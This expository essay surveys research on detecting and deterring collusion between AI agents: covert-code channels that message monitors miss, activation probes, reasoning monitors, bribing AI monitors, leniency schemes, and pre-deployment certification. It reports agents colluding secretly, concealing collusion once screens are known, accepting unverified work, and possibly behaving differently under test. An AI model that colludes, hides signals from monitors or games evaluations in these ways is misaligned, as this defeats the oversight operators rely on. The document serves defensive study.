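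Suppose a firm bids 100 in each of 1,000 auctions and wins 300 of them, and in only one of these did a rival bid less than 102. If it had always bid 102, it would have won 299 contracts and earned 2 more on each. With a cost of c per contract, its profit would have changed by

299 × (102 − c) − 300 × (100 − c) = 498 + c,

which is a gain whatever the cost. Nor does it matter what the firm knew about its rivals, since it could have raised every bid by 2 without knowing anything. A competing firm would therefore have raised its bids. A member of a cartel might not, because it has agreed on a price and expects the other members to stay well above it.

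In *Data Driven Regulation*, an earlier version of the work, Chassang and colleagues describe "safe tests", which competitive bidders always pass but colluding bidders may pass too, so a failure is much more informative than a pass. These tests are attractive for testing AI agents because they need only the bids, not data on costs. But they assume that a competing bidder wants profit and bids competently. A language model could fail because it misunderstands the auction, has instructions not to raise its prices, or prefers round numbers, which leave gaps between bids. When the agents' objectives are unknown, a failure therefore rules out competent, profit-seeking competition but does not establish that there is a cartel.

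Some patterns are suspicious only in certain auctions. Two firms that take turns winning may be sharing out contracts, or the last winner may be busy and so bid higher. The second explanation is realistic because Bajari and Ye found that a fully booked firm bid higher than an idle one by about 17% of the official cost estimate. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions*, therefore focus on auctions where the winning and losing bids almost tie. Competing firms that submit nearly the same bid should be similar in other respects, so the previous loser should win about half of these auctions. If it wins most of them, a difference in costs is unlikely to explain the pattern.

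A screen for collusion may become less useful once firms know about it. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that after an intervention, firms' bids no longer failed a test for bid rigging, although other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had begun to conceal it. Training AI agents to pass a screen could likewise lead them to conceal collusion without stopping it.

### Comparing a partner with an outsider

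Reading the agents' messages may be enough to detect collusion when the agents plan openly, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. But in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, monitors often failed to notice when agents recognised a partner. Two agents that share a private convention can exchange information in messages that look ordinary to everyone else. If those messages are statistically identical to innocent ones, no monitor that reads only the messages can detect them better than chance.

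Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, examines how the recipient of a message acts. The test rewords a logged message without changing its meaning, then replays the moment to two listeners, the intended partner and an outsider. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history but none of the partner's private instructions or notes. If the wording carries a private signal, rewording the message should change what the partner does but not what the outsider does.

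For each listener, the test measures how far the probabilities of its actions shift:

D = ½ × Σ |p(action | original) − p(action | reworded)|.

Suppose the partner lowers its price in 80% of replays with the original message and 20% of those with the reworded one, and otherwise keeps its price. Its D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price 30% of the time in both cases, its D is 0. The score is the difference between the two D values, here 0.6. Denamganaï also corrects for the shift that chance alone would produce.

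The experiment simulated markets with three buyers and three sellers, all running DeepSeek V4 Flash. It ran ten markets of each of five kinds. In four of the kinds, two sellers shared a bonus that depended on their combined profit, and in two of those four, they also had instructions for a private code. A second language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read all the sellers' messages and judged whether there was collusion.

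| Market | Partner–outsider score (95% interval) | Markets the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No instructed collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, plus a stated intention that agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 (both code-plus-intention cases together) |
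| Code, plus a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | see above |

The score separated the markets with a code from those without one, while the monitor flagged nearly everything. When the monitor read only the messages of the seller sending the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets. The nine flags in the first row, which Denamganaï treats as false alarms, may have been correct about the sellers' conduct, because those sellers were talking openly about minimum prices even though nobody had told them to collude.

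The score missed collusion that came from the shared bonus alone. It detects a private channel, which two honest colleagues with their own shorthand might also have, and it detects only signals that rewording removes. The conditions were favourable because the experimenter supplied the code, a script wrote the speaker's messages, and the colluders did not know about the test. The score will also shrink if the agents are copies and their convention comes from their common training, because the outsider will follow it too.

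To use the test, an observer needs the partner's complete prompts and the ability to rerun the partner's model. A company has both for its own agents but usually not for an outside supplier's.

### Reading several agents' activations

The identification problem would be easier if an observer could look inside the agents. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* trains a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the activations of agents that were told to collude from those of honest agents. The probe gives each agent a score, and the paper compares five ways of judging a whole group.

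The simplest way to score a group is to take the highest score of any agent in it. Another method, designed for two colluders among four agents, uses the gap between the average of the two highest scores and the average of the two lowest. Suppose a group with two colluders scores 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2. The highest score is 2.1 and the gap is 2.0. An honest group discussing a sensitive subject might score 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, which gives the same highest score but a gap of only 0.1. Comparing agents can cancel out an influence that they all share, but for the same reason it could miss a group in which all four collude.

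No single method was best in every setting, which fits the paper's statistical argument that the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one's activations reveal it. The observer knows neither. The number of possible colluding groups of two or more grows from 11 with four agents to over a million with 20.

The researchers trained the probes on 50 scenarios in which four agents vote as a committee, each run with and without two agents instructed to collude. They then tested the probes on other tasks without retraining. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a blackjack task with covert signals, the best method for each of four open-weight models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts and had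 seen examples of collusion, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most colluding runs when false alarms must be rare. On a harder set that included sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method with Llama 3.1 70B caught only 38% of colluding runs at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest ones.

The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. The researchers used Shi and colleagues' code-checking task, as Cahyono did. At least one agent accepted unverified work in 229 of 480 rounds, but an agent put collusive reasoning into words in only two of those rounds. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, another reached 0.64, and three were at chance.

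These results could mean that uninstructed collusion looks different inside a model, or that there was little collusion to find. An agent that accepts work it cannot verify is not necessarily coordinating with anyone, and the researchers say that some cases may be poor judgement. The probes may have learned to recognise only agents that are following an instruction to collude in secret.

The paper also cites a follow-up by Das and colleagues in which agents knew they were being monitored. The probes still ranked colluding runs above honest ones fairly well, but at a fixed threshold they sometimes detected far fewer of the colluding runs. An observer also needs access to each agent's activations, which a company will rarely have for agents that another developer runs.

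### Reading the agents' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which might reveal why they chose a high price. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, argue that reading this reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. They had nine models set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two sellers, and eight of those models also did so in markets with three. They measured collusion by profit, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the highest joint profit.

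They then checked in two ways whether the models' reasoning matched their behaviour. They compared the influences a model mentioned, such as its rival's price, with those that a statistical analysis found in the data. They also compared how often the model sounded cooperative or competitive with how often it priced above or below its rival's last price. The table shows the four models that earned more than the competitive profit when there were two sellers.

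| Model | Collusion | Match between stated and actual influences (1 = perfect) | Mismatch between stated and actual stance (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

Across all nine models, collusion was not significantly correlated with the match in the third column (rank correlation −0.30, p = 0.43). GPT-5 colluded even though its stated influences matched its behaviour best, so an auditor who searched only for unfaithful reasoning could overlook it. Sonnet colluded most and had one of the poorest matches.

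However, Lee and Park never gave the reasoning to a monitor and asked it to find collusion. Faithful reasoning should make that task easier, and they accept that a regulator could recognise coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. Their evidence shows that unfaithful reasoning is a poor warning sign of collusion, which is much weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect collusion". Nine models are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship between unfaithfulness and collusion.

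The comparison of stances counts two sellers that hold the same high price as neutral, although this is the most stable form of collusion. Any profit above the competitive level also counts as collusion, so a model that charged high prices out of caution would be classed as colluding. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. A more direct test would give current agents different private objectives and have monitors read their reasoning, both when the agents have agreed to collude and when they have not.

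### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pairs of agents collude, and a detector catches half of them while also flagging 5% of innocent pairs. It flags 50 of the 100 colluding pairs and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. The share of flagged pairs that collude is

50 / (50 + 495) ≈ 9%.

A detector that caught 38% of colluding pairs and flagged 1% of innocent ones, as the best probe did on the harder set, would do better. It would flag 38 colluding pairs and 99 innocent ones, so about 28% of its flags would be correct. The share of pairs that collude matters just as much. If it were 10%, about 53% of the first detector's flags would be correct. Nobody knows the true rate among deployed agents, and it cannot be estimated from experiments that instruct agents to collude.

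The company should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. If it removed every flagged pair, it would lose about ten innocent pairs for each colluding one. If it reviewed their work by hand, it would need 11 reviews to find each colluding pair, which is worthwhile if the damage from leaving that pair undetected outweighs the effort of 11 reviews. It can also focus on pairs with a strong incentive to collude, where collusion is probably more common.

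A second test helps if its errors have different causes from the first's. The first detector flags a colluding pair ten times as often as an innocent one, so a flag multiplies the odds of collusion by 10, from 1:99 to 10:99. A flag from an independent test of the same quality would raise the odds to 100:99, a probability of about 50%, and a flag from a third such test would raise the probability to about 91%. Running the same detector again adds much less if the pair's harmless shorthand triggered the first flag.

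Repeated testing also creates more false alarms. If the company tested every pair weekly and each result were independent, 93% of innocent pairs would be flagged at least once within a year. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes statistical methods that avoid this by accumulating evidence. In the simplest case, the company multiplies the odds that a pair is colluding by 10 after every flag and by 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 after every clear result, and accuses the pair only when the product of these factors reaches 100. An innocent pair then has at most a 1% chance of ever being accused, however long the testing lasts. But if only 1% of pairs collude, about half of the accused pairs could still be innocent. The researchers have not yet tested these methods on a large scale.

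The calculation changes again if all 10,000 pairs run the same model, because an average collusion rate of 1% might then mean a 1% chance that every pair colludes. The detector would flag about 500 pairs if none of them colluded and about 5,000 if they all did, so the total would be much stronger evidence than any single flag. But this also depends on the detector's errors being independent. If a harmless habit of the model triggers the detector, it could flag thousands of pairs at once, and the company would again have to find out whether they were colluding or only shared a habit.

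## Can incentives and rules prevent collusion among agents of unknown type?

A company that cannot reliably detect collusion can still try to set rules that give agents no incentive to collude. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who have private information and their own interests. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that its tools suit groups of language-model agents, because a supervising agent can't see everything the others have read and done, and their goals may differ from its own. Ordinary mechanisms give each agent a reason to behave well as long as the others do, so they can fail when several agents secretly agree to misbehave.

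### Outbidding the bribe

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole analysed a basic case in which a supervisor watches a worker on behalf of a principal and sometimes finds hard evidence about the worker, which it can hide but not forge. The worker may then bribe the supervisor to hide it. Suppose B monitors A and finds a fault that would lose A 10 points if reported. A will give B up to 10 points to hide the fault, so the company can keep B honest by offering it at least 10 points for the evidence. If A can offer only favours that are worth half as much to B as A gives up, a reward of 5 points is enough. The company can also make A's reward depend less on its work, which gives A less reason to bribe B but also less reason to work well.

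Tirole's approach leads to the *collusion-proofness principle*. Suppose that under some set of rules, A gives B 6 points to stay silent. The company could get the same result by no longer asking for the evidence and moving 6 points from A to B itself, which would leave A and B nothing to arrange in secret. The company can therefore achieve anything with collusion-proof rules that it can achieve with rules that lead to collusion. Collusion can still hurt the company, because the best collusion-proof rules may be worse for it than the rules it would choose if collusion were impossible.

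The principle can fail when the company doesn't know which monitors would take a bribe. Suppose 80% of monitors are faithful and would report the fault without a reward. The company can't tell which ones they are, so it has to pay every monitor 10, although the reward changes the behaviour of only 20%. If an unreported fault does damage of 30, the reward prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than the 10 it pays, so the company does better to tolerate some bribery. The reward is worth paying only if the damage exceeds 50.

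### Colluders that do not know each other's types

Tirole's worker and supervisor know everything relevant to their deal, so they agree on a bribe whenever one would benefit both. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) studies agents that have secrets from each other as well as from the principal. Economists often model the secret agreement between such agents as a second mechanism inside the principal's. A go-between asks each agent for its type, tells the agents what to report to the principal and arranges side payments. As in a bidding ring, the agreement has to give every type a reason to join and to be honest with the go-between, which rules out many deals that fully informed colluders would make.

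The right incentives and rules can let a principal do as well as if collusion were impossible, provided the agents' types are independent and the principal may offer each agent different terms. If it has to offer all agents the same terms, collusion can leave it worse off. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) found that collusion also hurts a principal that provides a public good when the agents' types are positively correlated.

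If agents don't collude, a principal can use correlations in their private information to keep them honest. Suppose two suppliers' costs usually rise and fall together. The principal can ask both for their costs and penalise a mismatch, so neither wants to exaggerate if the other is honest. But colluding suppliers can exaggerate together, and the principal then has to settle for a less efficient outcome. A company takes the same risk if it rewards copies of a model for agreeing with each other's reviews.

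Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed in 2006 that the principal often loses nothing to collusion, even in many cases where types are correlated. Their *robustly collusion-proof* rules work regardless of how the colluders bargain or what they know about each other. The basic idea is to fix the principal's payoff and let the agents bear the consequences of anything they do together.

In the example of the two code checkers, suppose a working piece of code is worth 5 to the company, and a faulty piece that it ships loses it 5. With honest checking, the agents produce one working piece a round on average and earn 1.2 between them, so the company keeps 3.8. The company could instead take a fixed 3.8 every round, whatever the agents do, and leave them the rest. Honest checking would still earn them 1.2. If they accepted everything, the gains from working pieces and the losses from faulty ones would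 cancel out, and the agents would lose the 3.8 they owe the company.

Che and Kim assume that agents care only about their average payoffs and accept the rules before they can collude. The agents must also be able to bear losses, which is doubtful for a program that owns nothing, and the company must eventually learn what the code was worth. Such rules protect only the principal, so they would not help buyers facing a cartel of selling agents, whose owners are happy with high prices.

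### Keeping the monitor's price secret

Side deals are harder to make when the parties don't know each other's incentives, so a principal might create that uncertainty on purpose. Ortner and Chassang studied how a principal could do this by randomizing monitors' incentives (*Making Corruption Harder*, 2017).

Suppose A gains 10 by cheating and faces a penalty of 22 if B reports it, for a net loss of 12. B's price, meaning the smallest bribe it would accept, is 6. If A knows this, it cheats, pays B 6 and keeps 4. Now suppose that only B knows its price, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, so the average is still 6. An offer of b succeeds with probability b/12, and A expects

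(b/12) × (10 − b) − (1 − b/12) × 12.

If A offers the monitor a bribe of 6, it fails half the time and A loses 4 on average. A's best offer is 11, which nearly always succeeds but is more than A gained by cheating, so A still loses about 1.9 on average. A therefore does better not to cheat, even though the average monitor is no harder to bribe than before.

In Ortner and Chassang's model, a monitor's price depends on its wage, because the principal fires a monitor if it discovers a false report. If the chance of discovery is 20%, a monitor that earns 30 expects to lose 6 by lying, so its price is 6. To deter A with a fixed and known wage, the principal would have to pay 50, which raises the price to 10. By their formula, the cheapest random scheme in this example needs an average price of only about 2.7. A simpler scheme gives 45% of monitors a price of 10 and the others a price of 0. A then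 gains nothing if it pays 10, and gains nothing on average if it offers a tiny bribe, because that bribe fails 45% of the time. Ortner and Chassang compare such a scheme to Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

Random incentives can backfire if monitors already differ in how reluctant they are to take a bribe. If randomising makes half the monitors cheaper to bribe and half more expensive, some will accept a bribe they would have refused, and others will refuse one they would have accepted. Ortner and Chassang show that randomising helps the principal if low levels of reluctance are the most common, and hurts it if high levels are.

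A principal usually won't know which case it is in, and the number of reports is a poor guide because it can fall while cheating rises. Suppose 200 agents cheat and half the monitors refuse their bribes, which produces 100 reports. If 300 agents cheat after a policy change and only 30% of monitors refuse, the number falls to 90. Ortner and Chassang propose comparing how often monitors with different incentives report under the current policy. The principal should then shift slightly towards the mix of incentives that would produce more reports if the cheaters behaved as they do now. It can do this without verifying any reports.

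#### What gives an AI monitor a price?

An AI monitor earns no wage, but it can still require a bribe to stay silent if silence would set back its own objective. A self-serving B that stayed silent would give up the reward for reporting and risk losing points, or its job, if the company found out. A faithful B may refuse a bribe of any size. Training can also make a model reluctant to take a bribe for reasons unrelated to incentives. This reluctance may not translate into a stable minimum bribe, since some models in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments refused a secret tool when it was described as unfair but always accepted the same tool when the wording was neutral.

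A copy of B could guess much about which offers B would accept by considering what it would accept itself. An outsider could try the offer on other copies of B until it found wording that worked. Neither could work out a number that the company drew at random and put in B's private instructions. The company should therefore vary the reward or audit rate it announces to each monitor, and not rely on the model's trained reluctance being secret.

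The scheme also requires that B cannot prove its price to A. A learns little from B's claim alone, because a monitor with a low price would claim a high one to get a larger bribe. But if B could show A its instructions in a way that A could verify, they could agree on a bribe as easily as if A already knew the price. Commitment devices like those of DiGiovanni and Clifton would therefore weaken this defence.

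A's uncertainty about B's type also protects the company. Suppose A knows that a self-serving B would accept 6 and a faithful B would report the offer. A gains 4 if B is self-serving and loses 12 if B is faithful, so A benefits from cheating on average only if the probability that B is self-serving is above 75%. At the 20% prior, A wouldn't cheat. In the earlier example, a self-serving A facing its own copy put that probability at exactly 75%, so it would just break even. If A doesn't know B's price either, its best offer to the copy would lose it about 4.4 on average.

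### Rewards for confessing and reporting

Competition authorities try to break up cartels by letting the first member that confesses go unpunished. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a cartel of European truck makers, which the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

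Suppose A and B are already colluding and each expects to gain another 6 from it. If one confesses first, it goes free and the other pays a fine of 14. With r as the probability that B will confess, A expects

6 × (1 − r) − 14r = 6 − 20r

from staying quiet. It expects 0 from confessing, if it gets in first, so it confesses when r is above 30%. Immunity makes collusion fragile, but two agents that trust each other can still both stay quiet. If the company also pays 4 for the first confession, the threshold falls to 10%. With a reward above 6, A does best to confess whatever it expects of B.

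Agents could collude repeatedly and take turns confessing to collect the reward. Idowu and colleagues take this danger from a 2023 paper by Banerjee. The company can prevent it by keeping the reward well below the fine. If it pays the agent that confesses 7 and fines the other 14, the pair loses 7 each time, more than it could make from a short spell of collusion. But this works only if the fined agent cannot escape the fine by returning under a new name.

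#### False reports

A self-serving agent may also accuse an innocent partner to collect the reward. Suppose the company investigates every report, pays R if it confirms the accusation and charges the accuser P if it doesn't. It confirms a true report with probability v and a false one with probability f. True reports pay and false ones don't if

f / (1 − f) < P / R < v / (1 − v).

With a reward of 6 and investigations that confirm 70% of true reports and 20% of false ones, any charge between 1.5 and 14 works. If they confirm 50% of true reports and 40% of false ones, the charge has to be between 4 and 6. If the company can't tell true reports from false ones at all, no charge works. Even with rewards for reporting, the company therefore still has to be able to detect collusion, though it can concentrate its investigations on cases an insider has reported. Idowu and colleagues expect verification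 to be difficult with AI agents, which may offer opaque summaries or probabilities as evidence, whereas a human insider could hand over e-mails.

Banerjee proposed a rule for pricing programs that does not require an accusation. The first seller to cut its price gets a revenue guarantee, which pays out only if the others punish it by cutting theirs. Every seller then wants to cut first, so in theory prices fall to the competitive level and the guarantee never pays out. In practice, the authority would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since rivals respond to price cuts in both cases.

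#### Retaliation

Colluders may deter reports by threatening potential reporters. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that such threats are effective when the principal always acts on reports, because the wrongdoer can infer from any intervention that someone reported it. The principal should therefore respond less predictably.

Suppose A threatens to take 10 points from B if the company ever inspects A's work. If the company inspects after every report and at no other time, reporting loses B 10 points, so B needs a reward of more than 10 to report. If the company instead inspects 80% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one, A will sometimes carry out its threat even when B has kept quiet. Reporting then raises B's expected loss by only 5 points, from 3 to 8. The drawback is that the company wastes some inspections and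 doesn't act on some reports. With AI agents, the company could make it harder for A to detect an inspection by inspecting a copy of A's work without A's knowledge.

### Measures proposed for AI agents

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They propose a version of each for AI agents. Much of their paper is a list of options, and they discuss few tests of how well these work on AI agents.

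Sanctions are among the measures with some experimental support. They can lower an agent's reward, remove its tools, memory or communication channels, or exclude it from a market temporarily or permanently. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing programs learned to collude through trial and error. Penalizing programs for charging more than the market average reduced collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it. Because this penalty depends only on price, an overseer can apply it without proving collusion, but it would also penalize a seller that charged more for a better product.

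Unlike the simulated programs, real agents can leave and come back. A developer might change a few parameters of a banned agent and release it as a new one. Idowu and colleagues note that nobody has settled when a modified model counts as a different agent. Fining the owner would avoid this problem if the owner is known and can pay. Deciding whom to punish is also hard when several agents, or their shared training, contributed to the result.

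To get collusion reported, Idowu and colleagues suggest paying bounties to ordinary agents, adding "shadow" agents that only observe, and using agents that disrupt the market to see whether suspicious coordination survives. The closest test of these ideas is in Colosseum, where colluding pairs lost most of their advantage when a monitor told the whole team about secret plans. But that monitor was designed to report faithfully, and none of the proposals explains how to get honest reports from agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, which generally saw the other agents as helpers.

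Using different models has been tested more directly. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when sellers differed in algorithm or patience, but not when they were two sizes of the same model. Using different models also makes it less likely that all the agents share a hidden objective, which matters more for agents that check code than for sellers whose stated goal is profit.

Rotating partners should make it harder for agents to reward and punish each other. When the two code checkers always work together, an agent that breaks the agreement gains 0.2 once, then loses 0.4 in every later round. If the company instead draws each agent's partner at random from 20 others every round, the agent meets the partner it betrayed only once in 20 rounds on average, and its expected loss falls to 0.02 a round. It would then keep to the agreement only if it valued each round at least 0.91 times as much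 as the one before, up from a third. Rotation protects less well if agents tell each other who has broken an agreement.

Rotation also does nothing about agents that collude out of habit. Frequent rotation might even spread the habit, since newcomers to Cahyono's pairs often began to collude while the reward continued. Clearing agents' memory at each rotation would be safer, but agents on long projects would lose information they need. Repairing the faulty channel that had made the rule impossible to follow also largely stopped Cahyono's pairs from accepting unverified work.

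Idowu and colleagues also recommend restricting what agents can see and say, for example by delaying market data, hiding identities or allowing only messages in a fixed format. Some of these restrictions conflict with other measures. An agent limited to fixed-format messages may be unable to report a cartel, and anonymity makes it harder to give agents a reputation. A platform could still track reputations by keeping a private record of who is behind each pseudonym. Idowu and colleagues accept that such restrictions also hinder useful cooperation and that no single design will suit every task.

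### Certifying agents before use

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes testing how agents behave before letting them make decisions in markets. The law in most major economies punishes explicit agreements but tolerates tacit collusion, partly because people find it hard to sustain. The paper argues that AI agents remove this justification, since they can keep prices high without leaving evidence of an agreement or an intention to collude. It concludes that a firm should have to show that such an agent competes before using it.

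In the experiments, two copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model (7 billion parameters) set prices for 300 rounds. The market was the same kind that Keppo and colleagues used, with the same competitive price ($1.47) and the same price that maximizes joint profit ($1.92). The table gives averages over 20 runs. The last column shows profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the highest joint profit, with 95% confidence intervals.

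| Condition | Average price | Gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Also told that their behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Also told that their thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Also told that both will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Fined by a "warden" model | $1.64 | 0.39 ± 0.22 |
| Activations adjusted towards competition | $1.49 | 0.01 ± 0.04 |

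Telling the agents that their behaviour would be monitored seems to have helped a little, but the runs varied so much that chance could explain the drop in profit. Prices fell when the agents were told that both their behaviour and their thoughts would be monitored, and this result is more convincing. Telling them only that their thoughts would be monitored had no visible benefit. When the researchers had hinted that the agents should collude, this even increased collusion, although the agents' written reasoning did not look noticeably more collusive.

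The test of fines is weak evidence about fines in general. The warden, another copy of the language model, took only a few percent of the agents' profit, while collusion had raised that profit by about 23%. We should not expect a fine smaller than the gain to deter collusion. The small model also kept prices high when told to avoid collusion, but this may be peculiar to that model, since the paper reports that such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

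Only adjusting the model's activations brought the agents close to competition. The researchers identified the rounds that most changed later profits, and used the activations from those rounds to find a direction that separated moves towards collusion from moves towards competition. Pushing the model one way along this direction produced nearly competitive prices, and pushing it the other way raised the gain from collusion to 0.78. A language model that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout, and seven models used as judges did no better. This shows that a model's reasoning can fail to reflect its behaviour after researchers alter its activations. It is weaker evidence about unaltered models, whose reasoning did change when the researchers openly told them to collude.

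The paper does not design a full certification but lists what one would need:

- Test materials must stay secret and change often.
- Testers should judge an agent by its prices and profits, not its reasoning, and should also fail agents that avoid excess profit only by pricing irrationally.
- The agent must face varied partners, including copies of itself and known colluders.
- A certificate should cover one fixed set of instructions, and any later change to the instructions or the model should void it.

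An agent might compete during the test and collude afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars limited their emissions only under test conditions. The paper suggests using the model's activations to estimate whether it represents its situation as a test, and then adjusting them so that it doesn't. Nobody has shown that this would work against an agent that is trying to pass. Testers also need to know what competition would look like. They can calculate this in a simulated market with known costs and demand, but there is no comparable benchmark for two agents checking code, or for most other jobs where agents could collude.

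### Letting misaligned AIs compete

Competition could also remove the need to find an agent with the right objective. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI advisers before acting. The advisers have information the user lacks, and each has its own preferences about what the user does. The AIs' providers first choose how their AIs will converse. The user learns how each one behaves and then decides how to question them.

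The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' objectives comes close to the user's. Let Uᵢ(a, y) be adviser i's payoff if the user takes action a in situation y, and let u(a, y) be the user's. There must be weights wᵢ that are zero or positive and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In geometric terms, the user's objective lies within ε of the *convex hull* of the advisers' objectives, apart from a constant. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each want good treatment but also favour a different company's drugs. If the other companies lose what one gains from a prescription, the biases cancel in the average, even though every adviser is biased.

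The first theorem concerns cases where one perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action. If some weighted average of the advisers' objectives is within ε of the user's objective, then in every Nash equilibrium the user does at least as well as with such an adviser, minus 2ε. The proof relies on the fact that any adviser could switch to being fully helpful, and the user would then take the best action whichever adviser had switched. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching, so each likes the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the fully informed one. The weighted average of their objectives is therefore also at least as high in equilibrium as with full information. Since this average is within ε of the user's objective, the user is at most 2ε worse off in equilibrium.

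A second version does not require that an aligned adviser could reveal the best action. The user tests all the advisers and then relies only on the best one, with the same 2ε guarantee.

#### How plausible the condition is

Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of one prompt, and rate films under 100 rewordings of another. They compared the ethical judgements with those the model gave under the original prompt, and the film ratings with average human ratings. The best weighted average of the answers had about 52% less squared error than the best single rewording on ethics, and about 71% less on films. A plain average did worse than the best single rewording on films, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't require the user to know the weights.

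The tests measure average error, whereas the condition as stated limits the error for every action and situation (the proof needs this limit only for outcomes that could arise). All 100 versions also came from a single model. If every provider's AI shares a bias, such as wanting users to depend on it, no weighted average removes the bias, so competition doesn't protect against it. Adding copies of one adviser doesn't help, because any weighted average of the copies is the same as the original.

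#### What if the advisers coordinate?

The theorem requires the advisers to take account of one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge puts the probability of guilt at two-thirds, and receives a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each side plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence reveals just enough to get all innocent defendants and half the guilty ones acquitted. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3 instead of 2, even though the two sides' payoffs add up to the judge's. In equilibrium, the prosecutor would respond by revealing the truth.

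The convex-hull condition makes it harder for the advisers to defeat the theorem by agreeing to withhold information, although a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that one adviser could make alone. If the condition holds exactly, anything that hurts the user lowers the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, so at least one adviser with a positive weight must lose. That adviser could tell the user the truth and restore the better outcome. Repeating the game doesn't help the others silence it if they can punish it only through what they tell the user, because it can reveal the truth again in every round.

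Side payments can break this protection. Suppose the user's objective gives adviser 1's payoff a weight of 0.9 and adviser 2's a weight of 0.1. If the user learns the truth, adviser 1 gets 0.5 and adviser 2 gets 0, so the user gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If both advisers hide it, adviser 1 gets 0.4, adviser 2 gets 0.6 and the user gets 0.42. Adviser 1 would normally reveal the truth, but adviser 2 can pay it 0.2 to keep quiet, which leaves them with 0.6 and 0.4. Equal weights would prevent this if a payment is worth as much to the adviser that receives it as to the one that makes it, because the advisers' total payoff would then rise and fall with the user's. A threat to harm adviser 1 in another market could have the same effect as a payment.

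Adviser 2 can carry out such a deal only if it knows that adviser 1 would accept the payment and not report the offer. Collina and colleagues don't address this question, because the advisers in their model know each other's objectives. When advisers don't, secrecy about the price one would accept for staying silent, or a reward for reporting offers, could help keep them competing. Neither would help if all the advisers shared the same bias, since they could then mislead the user without any agreement.
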